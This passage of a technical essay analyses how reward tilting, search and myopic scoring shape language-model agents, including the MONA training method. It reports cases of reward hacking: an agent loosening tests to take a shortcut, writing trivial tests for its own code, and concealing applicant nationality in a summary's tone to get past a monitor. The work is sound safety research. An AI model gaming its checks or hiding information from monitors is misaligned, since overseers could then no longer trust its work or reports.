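Suppose β = 0.5 and the base model is equally likely to take either of two actions. The safe action earns 1. The gamble earns 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Under the trajectory tilt, the safe action has weight e² = 7.4 and the gamble has weight 0.1 · e⁶ + 0.9 = 41.2, so the gamble has probability 85%. Tilting only the actions, by their expected rewards, gives the gamble, whose expected reward is 0.3, a weight of e^0.6 = 1.8 and a probability of 20%.

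| | Base model | Trajectory tilt, on paper | Same action probabilities, real environment | Tilt of actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Gamble pays off, if taken | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average reward | 0.65 | 2.64 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | 0 | 2.09 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Average reward − β · KL | 0.65 | 1.60 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

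An agent that copies the trajectory tilt's action probabilities gets less reward than the unchanged base model, even though the tilt itself looks far better than the other rules. Of the tilt's 2.09 nats, 1.82 come from making the gamble succeed, which no choice of actions can do.

The same calculation is correct for text. If the gamble's outcome were the model's own next token, the exact next-token rule would start the gamble 85% of the time and then choose the winning token 98% of the time.

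The two tilts differ less when they are mild. At β = 2, the agent takes the gamble 45% of the time under the trajectory tilt and 41% under the action tilt. Strengthening the tilt to β = 0.25 raises the first figure to 99.7% and lowers the second to 6%.

### Averaging over what the agent does not choose

Levine (2018) gives the standard treatment in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. He attaches to each step a variable that marks the step as "optimal" with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The distribution over trajectories, given that every step was optimal, is the trajectory tilt. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) notes that this inference covers the agent's future observations as well as its actions.

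Levine works backwards from the last step and finds that an action's value depends on the logarithm of the average exponentiated value of the possible next states. One very good outcome can dominate this average even if it is unlikely, which makes the agent seek risk. He explains this as the behaviour of an agent that is allowed to change its environment's dynamics, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change.

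His correction fixes the environment's probabilities at their true values and optimizes only the actions. Let h be the history so far, and let U(h) be the highest average future reward, minus the KL penalty, that the agent can achieve from there. With a general base model and temperature, the recursion is

Q(h, a) = r(h, a) + average over observations o of U(h, a, o)

U(h) = β · log Σ_a π_ref(a | h) · exp(Q(h, a)/β)

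π(a | h) = π_ref(a | h) · exp([Q(h, a) − U(h)]/β).

The exponential average still applies to the agent's own choices, because the agent can shift them, but observations get an ordinary average. *TreeHCA* (2026), a training method for search agents, also averages over the next observation when calculating a decision's value, although it measures success under a fixed policy rather than the best one.

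The recursion accounts for whether the agent can recover from bad luck. Suppose that after a failed gamble the agent can either give up and get a reward of 0 or take the safe option and get 1, and the base model is equally likely to do either. Then U after a failure is 0.72, and the gamble's value rises from 0.3 to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.95. The agent takes the gamble 47% of the time instead of 20%.

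If every action has only one possible result, there is nothing to average over and the two tilts agree. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) assumes this for websites, and *BEAP-Agent* (2026) for graphical interfaces. The assumption is reasonable for editing a local file, but not for a website whose contents change or a task that depends on someone's reply.

### When an agent takes its own actions as evidence

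An imitator can make a related mistake without any tilt. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records do not show what the expert knew. The model learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model acts for itself, it opens a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, but gets the frog half the time.

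The model has treated its own choice as if someone who knew the answer had made it. Ortega and colleagues argue that it should instead treat its actions as interventions, which provide evidence about the world only through their effects.

They test this with five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a model treats its own choices as evidence, picking a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, over any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, these odds are divided by only 3, so they end up twice as high as before the pick. In one of three sample runs, the model chose the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20, although it paid only five times. Another run also settled on a wrong machine. When the model treated its choices as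 interventions, all three runs explored more and ended up mostly on the best machine.

A language model agent can make the same mistake because it receives its own words and the environment's replies as the same kind of token. Engineers who write that a bug is in the date parser have usually checked, so an agent that writes this as a guess may continue as if it had checked. Ortega and colleagues explain that more recorded demonstrations do not solve the problem, because the records do not show what the expert knew. They propose letting the model act during training and having the expert show the action it would have taken in the same situation. They expect the effect to be negligible where observations are informative enough, as when a quick test would show that the date parser works. Reinforcement learning probably also helps, because the model is then trained on the results of its own guesses.

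The argument also applies to asking a model for a run that ends in success and then following its next action. Choosing the goal is itself an action, so it should not change beliefs about hidden facts. Tilting by trajectory introduces a milder form of the error of treating that choice as evidence. Suppose the gamble is to delete a file, which succeeds only if a backup exists, and the probability of a backup is 10%. A backup exists in 98% of the tilted runs that delete the file, although the agent has learned nothing about backups.

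### Environments that allow another try

The lucky outcomes that a trajectory tilt favors can be real gains if one can run the environment many times and keep a single run. In the gamble example, ten runs of the base model include at least one winning gamble 40% of the time, so the best of ten earns 1.80 on average, while the safe action earns 1. This works if the run's product can be kept, such as a file that a coding agent has repaired. If one has to repeat the chosen actions in the real environment, the luck does not carry over, and the average falls to 0.72.

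In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) selected among complete runs on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Each run started in a fresh virtual machine. One model described what each action had changed, and another compared the descriptions and picked a run. Choosing among ten runs raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 49.8% to 60.2%. An earlier agent that used GPT-5 and selected at every step reached 63.4%, but because the agents differed, this comparison does not isolate the effect of selecting whole runs instead of steps. A single run cost $0.72 on average, so ten cost more than $7 per task, and judging them added $0.03.

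Agents that only read are easier to run repeatedly because nothing has to be reset between runs. *TRACE* (2026) selects among 16 complete runs of web search agents. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, it scored 74.3% with an open model from OpenAI, compared with 66.0% for a majority vote.

Particle methods also need to copy runs that are still in progress. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential Monte Carlo to agents in a simulated shop, a simulated science laboratory and a crafting game. The base model proposes the actions and the simulator supplies the observations, so the probabilities of both cancel from the weights. The method therefore works with closed models that do not reveal token probabilities. It beat prompting methods and, with enough compute, an agent trained with GRPO.

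Their formulation treats the environment's transitions as part of the policy, so its target is the full trajectory tilt, which also favours lucky transitions. However, they train the value model on plain future reward because this is simpler than estimating the exponential average. For the gamble, such a model would learn the plain average of 0.3. The final selection still favours lucky runs, since the method can return the run with the highest total reward. That is legitimate in a simulator, where failed runs waste only compute.

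Until recently, copying a software environment in the middle of a run was slow. In a text-only task, an agent can backtrack by deleting the end of its history, but this doesn't uninstall packages or restore deleted files. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured 14.2 seconds per restore for a common method that copies the files, restarts the agent and repeats its earlier actions. DeltaBox saves only what has changed in the files and running programs since the last checkpoint. A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds and runs while the model is responding, and a restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. In tree searches on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, managing saved states took 1–2% of the running time, compared with 39–51% for other systems.

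Letting an agent restore earlier states quickly removes another limit on optimization. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) observes that agents explore fewer alternatives when backtracking is slow. *Planarian* (2026) let a model return to saved points in video games. Within 100 steps, the model scored 15 times as high in Mario as it did without saved points, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and Minecraft. Because the model could retry, these scores are weak evidence of how well it would do in one attempt.

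The total optimization from such searches is also becoming harder to calculate. In *TreeFlex* (2026), the model decides which saved state to continue from, so there is no fixed number of candidates or block length to put into the best-of-n formula. The formula also requires independent samples from the base model, but *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps a memory of earlier attempts when it restores the files and the agent's context, so the new attempt is not independent.

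### Choosing before acting

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) studies environments whose state cannot be saved and restored mid-run. The paper counts ordinary software containers among these, because background programs may not survive a restore and rerunning the same commands can give different results. DeltaBox has since made this much less of an obstacle for sandboxes, but the paper's methods remain useful where an action affects the outside world.

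Their one-step lookahead draws four candidate actions, scores them with a critic (a trained value model), and executes only the highest-scoring one. The critic predicts the average outcome of an action, so with a perfect critic the lookahead would never choose the gamble. They compared this with choosing among complete runs, each in a new container. The table gives the percentage of 50 SWE-bench Verified problems solved. Runs that broke off before submitting a solution could restart up to ten times.

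| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Best of 4 proposed actions at each step | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| Best of 5 complete runs | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Both | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Lookahead uses less compute than sampling several full runs, because it multiplies only the text that the model generates, while most of an agent's compute goes to reprocessing its long history. But for a run of 30 actions, its divergence bound is 19 nats, compared with 0.8 for the best of five runs. Lookahead also raised the critic's scores for runs that failed, which Zainullina and colleagues call value hacking. Using more than eight candidates brought no further gain.

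Some actions on websites are hard to reverse. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) separates safe actions, such as scrolling, from destructive ones, such as submitting a form or deleting an item, and tries the safe ones first. After a destructive action, it discards all earlier states and starts a new search tree from the current page. To backtrack, it repeats the stored steps in a second browser tab and stops the attempt if a page no longer matches its saved copy.

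On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, the system solved 54.6% with GPT-4o. On a 155-task subset, the agent solved 85 tasks without tree search and 80 with a simple tree search. Handling destructive actions did not change the total. Better rules for choosing the next action raised it to 91, and adding the second tab raised it to 93. Search therefore helped only after considerable work on when to act and how to backtrack.

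The system recognizes destructive actions in two ways. Before acting, it flags most buttons as potentially destructive, but only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to change stored data. After acting, it checks whether the browser sent a type of request that normally changes data. This second check is more reliable and keeps the search from relying on outdated states, but it can't prevent an unwanted purchase because the form has already been submitted.

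### Emails and payments

Restoring a sandbox does not undo an email or payment the agent has already sent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that even runs in separate virtual machines can interfere with each other through a shared mailbox, cloud storage or shopping cart. Their tests excluded eight tasks that needed a Google Drive account.

Selection cannot undo harm from the runs it rejects. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of sending a confidential file to the wrong person. With 16 parallel runs, the chance that at least one sends it is 15%, even if the selector rejects every run that did. The expected number of wrongly sent files is 16 times that of a single run. The bounds on best-of-n and quantilizers apply only to the chosen output, so they do not cover this harm.

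One remedy is to have every run draft the email but send only the selected draft. The agent then has to choose without seeing the reply. It could use a language model to predict the reply, as *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) does for environments in general, but some effects are hard to predict from text. For example, deleting a file may produce no informative output. Selecting on a single predicted reply also brings back the gamble's problem, because the winning draft may just have the luckiest prediction. Averaging several predictions for each draft reduces the effect of luck, but doesn't reduce errors that the predictor makes every time.

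## Does scoring one step at a time limit how far ahead an agent optimizes?

An agent that must choose an email before seeing any reply has to rely on a score for that action alone. Such a score is myopic if it ignores everything after the current step, as a check for syntax errors in a line of code does. An estimate of the chance that an entire code repair will succeed is non-myopic, even if the agent uses it to score one step at a time. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) defines a non-myopic score, the probability that an agent will complete its task given everything that has happened so far.

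Scoring one step at a time doesn't remove any foresight that comes from the base model, which may follow long plans because it learned to imitate people who make them. It also doesn't stop small gains from accumulating. For example, choosing between two candidates at each of 100 steps led to runs that the base model would almost never produce.

### Preparing a shortcut

Suppose a coding agent takes two steps. In the first, it can make an ordinary edit, which earns 0.2, or loosen a test, which earns 0. After an ordinary edit, the second step always earns 1. After loosening the test, the agent can do honest work, which earns 1, or take a shortcut, which earns 3. The base model loosens the test 1% of the time and, when it does, takes the shortcut half the time. The table compares tilting each step by its own reward with tilting the whole run by its total reward.

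| | Loosens the test (%) | Loosens it and takes the shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Myopic tilt, β = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Myopic tilt, β = 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Whole-run tilt, β = 0.5 | 15.8 | 15.6 |
| Whole-run tilt, β = 0.25 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

Loosening the test lowers the first step's reward by 0.2, so a stronger myopic tilt makes it less likely, while a stronger whole-run tilt makes it almost certain. If preparatory steps had the same immediate reward as their alternatives, myopic tilting would leave their probabilities unchanged. A hack that needed three such steps, each with a probability of 1%, would still have a one-in-a-million chance however small β was.

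Once the test is loose, however, the myopic tilt at β = 0.5 takes the shortcut 98% of the time. Myopia keeps the agent from working towards a shortcut but not from using one it comes across, which can happen at many points in a long run. With 100 opportunities, the base model loosens a test at least once in 63% of runs, compared with 49% for the myopic tilt.

### MONA: training without credit for later rewards

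*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. Its method (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through two or more steps that work only in combination. The method does not require anyone to recognize the hack.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the later rewards it makes possible. Under MONA, it gets credit only for

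immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a causal model of the training process, that the agent has no incentive to influence states or rewards after the current step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to influence all of them. An incentive to make the current step look good to the overseer remains.

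Two of their three experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. Both training methods used the same rewards, so they differed only in whether the second step's reward also reinforced the first step.

In the programming task, the model writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, its test used a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on tests that weren't used to calculate the reward.

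In the loan task, the model summarizes an application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalizes summaries that reveal the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A rewarded decision earns 1 and any other loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher without alerting the monitor by hiding the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant, for whom the rewarded decision is always rejection, than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent stayed near 0.4, and swapping nationalities made little difference.

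In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. The penalty therefore probably didn't cause the concealment. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third experiment is a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. An agent can hack the reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. The approval came from the value estimates of a policy that behaves as intended. An agent that optimized a single step did not learn to block the camera, and blocking became more common as the horizon grew longer. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents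 needed a longer horizon to do the task well. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that was using it every time when training began.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

An agent trained with MONA misses plans that are good for reasons the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers proposed MONA for later systems whose strategies people may not understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because people could usually detect and fix reward hacking in those systems.

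The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. A shorter horizon isn't always less effective, either. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to get the best possible total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. By the same kind of luck, a myopic agent could carry out a long hack if the early steps also earn high reward. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 criticism that a model can learn to optimize within its context even if its training is myopic.

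Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid world. In the original team's released data, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. Because these figures come from the original data, they confirm the first experiment's findings but do not replicate them.

Heath's new experiments replaced the ideal approval with classifiers trained to recognize intended behaviour and hacking. The best version never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at most things has little opportunity to hack. His training runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most settings only once. The result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and somewhat stronger evidence that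 it is hard to make useful.

### From training to sampling

MONA changes a model's weights, while a step-level tilt changes only how we sample from the model, so only part of the argument applies to both. As in the example with the loosened test, a myopic score gives a step no advantage for benefits that come later. This holds for samplers that fix each step before scoring the next, including token-level tilting and blockwise best-of-K.

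This limit does not apply to samplers that keep several partial runs. Suppose a particle filter weights each partial run, or particle, by the reward of its latest step. A particle that loosens the test gets a slightly lower weight after the first step, but a very large weight if it then takes the shortcut. Resampling copies the whole particle, including the loosened test. With enough particles, the filter samples from the whole-run tilt, so it loosens the test 16% of the time at β = 0.5, even though each score covers only one step. Selecting among complete runs by total reward also favours loosening the test.

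Sampling also cannot remove a plan the base model has already learned. If a trained model loosens the test in 60% of runs, the myopic tilt at β = 0.5 reduces this only to 50%. A myopic sampler applied to a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning therefore keeps most of that model's tendency to plan ahead.

### When the judge thinks ahead

If a judge approves steps for their long-run promise, the agent again optimizes over a long horizon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal long-range policy if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would obtain. If it equals the future reward that a human expert would obtain, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Similarly, in sampling, tilting every step by the lookahead value reproduces the tilt of the whole response. How far ahead an agent optimizes therefore depends on what the score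 predicts, and a sampler that handles one step at a time can optimize over an entire run.

MONA's protection comes from restricting the source of the foresight. In a further loan experiment, a frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The agent still optimized a single step, but nationality returned to the summaries because it helped the frozen model earn the reward. The agent did not need to coordinate with its own later steps for this to happen.

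Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to decline as approval depends more on outcomes. In their most restrictive version, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone. In a looser version, which the main experiments used, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the agent continued, but doesn't see how the agent would continue. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without reporting the problem. If the overseer instead runs the agent through the rest of the task in an accurate simulator, the incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

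Many step scores for language models are at the outcome-dependent end of this range because their training labels come from completed runs. The samplers described earlier that estimate a partial response's value by completing it several times are also at that end. The success probability in *From Outcomes to Steps* is an especially clear case because, for the base model, it is the lookahead value of a reward that admits only successful runs. Tilting by it at every step therefore reproduces those runs, provided that nothing depends on chance outcomes in the environment. If some of those runs succeed through a hack, the step score also raises the probability of the hack's first step.

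### How far ahead do the models themselves plan?

A model that predicts one token at a time can write a coherent argument or follow a project plan, since it learned from text in which people did so. Scoring one step at a time doesn't remove such plans. How much long-range optimization this allows depends on how well the model plans without the score.

Studies from 2026 give fairly low estimates of how far ahead models plan. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal state during reasoning. For the next two tokens, the correct token was among the top five predictions more than half the time, but longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a regular pattern. A model can still follow a long plan by writing it down and reading it back from its context.

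Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied plans that models write down. They had 27 models play a board game in which the first player with four pieces in a row wins. Full reasoning traces were available for 14 of the models, and the researchers extracted the moves considered in 9,696 of these traces. The models looked on average at most 1.8 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, whereas earlier research found that people look four to six ahead.

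They then compared two ways of predicting the move that a model finally chose. One used the whole tree of moves in the trace, and the other, a myopic rule, used only the position right after each candidate move. The myopic rule predicted better for every model they analysed. When only one prediction was right, it was the myopic one in 1,236 cases and the full-tree one in 512. Deleting paragraphs from the reasoning also suggested that the deeper moves had little influence. But even the myopic rule contains some foresight, because it gives credit for having three pieces in a row, which matters only because of what may come next. The analysis covers open models such as DeepSeek-R1, which newer systems have overtaken.

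*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how myopic selection affects agents that answer questions by following links through a network of facts. The researchers built traps, first steps that score well but lead away from the answer. Their comparison includes short lookahead, which simulates what follows each option, and their own method, FLARE, which simulates several steps, uses the results to revise the scores of earlier actions, and replans after every action. The last column of the table gives the average over eight combinations of model and agent design on a benchmark of complex questions.

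| Method | Chooses a trap first (%) | Recovers after its first error (%) | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring step | 55.6 | 5.4 | 59.8 |
| Beam search | 71.9 | 11.4 | 63.3 |
| Short lookahead | 23.6 | 22.4 | 66.5 |
| FLARE | 17.8 | 29.7 | 71.8 |

The methods the researchers compared all did equally well when forced to start with a correct step, and all failed when forced to start with a trap. The researchers also prove that, for any fixed beam width, there is an environment where beam search discards the best path at the first step. The proof allows the step scores to carry no information about the future, so it doesn't apply to a search with accurate lookahead values.

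The same failure to look ahead therefore keeps an agent from finding both useful and harmful plans. On a set of simulated household tasks, adding FLARE to an agent raised its success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without FLARE's search, which suggests that training can give a model comparable foresight.

Newer models still have trouble acting on delayed effects. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 frontier models run the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. In some versions, customers who received too little reduced their orders weeks later. Only three models (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2) earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. Nine of the models went through 323 quarters with such customers. In 21.4% of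 these quarters, the agent wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the falling orders. In 3.7% of the 323, it wrote this and also protected all its customers within three days.

Agents often failed to act on their own diagnosis. In 107 of 136 cases in which an agent wrote down a numerical forecast of demand, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. In early attempts to train a smaller open model, optimizing a daily measure of how well the agent restocked single items raised that measure but lowered the result over 90 days.

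### Small gains in reliability

An agent can also get further without looking further ahead, by making fewer mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how reliability at single steps affects the length of task that an agent can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one error ruins the task, the agent completes H steps with probability p^H. The length it completes with probability s is therefore

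H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 0.5, this gives about 69 steps at p = 99% and about 693 at p = 99.9%. A myopic score is enough for this improvement. Suppose a checker scores each step without considering what comes next, catches nine in ten wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and makes the agent rewrite whatever it rejects. Errors then fall from 1% to about 0.1% of steps.

The tilt is very mild at each step. If the checker raises the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% and changes nothing else, it adds 0.0067 nats of KL divergence per step, or 4.7 nats over 693 steps. The agent would complete a task of that length about once in 1,060 attempts without the checker, and half of the time with it. If the base model begins a certain harmful 693-step plan in one run in a hundred, the checker leaves that rate unchanged but makes the completed plan about 530 times as likely. Limits on single steps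 don't capture this effect because it builds up over the whole run, which is also why a run made up of 99th-percentile actions is not itself at the 99th percentile of runs.

Real errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, a task that required no planning. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free after 15 turns.

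To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier answers in the conversation. With a fully correct history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes these models made. The paper calls this self-conditioning, and found it in larger models too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

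Self-conditioning matters for tasks that tolerate some errors. It begins only after the first error, so it does not change the formula's result for tasks that a single error ruins. When a task tolerates errors, a step-level checker helps more than the number of errors it catches would suggest, because removing an error also prevents later ones. An agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes gains less from a checker, because it would have recovered from some of them anyway.

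The gain also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 49 of every 50 steps always succeed and the remaining one succeeds half the time. The average is again 99%, but a checker that only improves the easy steps achieves nothing. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their task leaves out the many possible actions and alternative plans of real agent work. The task also supplies the plan, so the experiment measures how long an agent can carry out a plan rather than how well it can plan ahead.

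### When step-level tilting is weak or strong

The following table shows how the effect of a step-level tilt over a long run depends on the score, the sampler, the base model and the task.

| Condition | Weak over a long run | Strong over a long run |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | The current step alone | The prospects of the whole run |
| Where the score comes from | A judgement made before any outcome | Outcomes of completed runs |
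| Early steps of the plan | Cost something or earn nothing extra | Earn a reward of their own |
| How the sampler commits | Fixes each step before scoring the next | Keeps several runs and selects after later rewards |
| What the base model does already | Rarely begins such plans | Often begins them but fails to finish |
| Errors along the way | A few hard steps that the score cannot improve | Many small errors that a checker can catch |
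| Differences between candidates | Few steps offer a real choice | Most steps offer a real choice |
| Score after success | All candidates tie | Candidates keep earning more |
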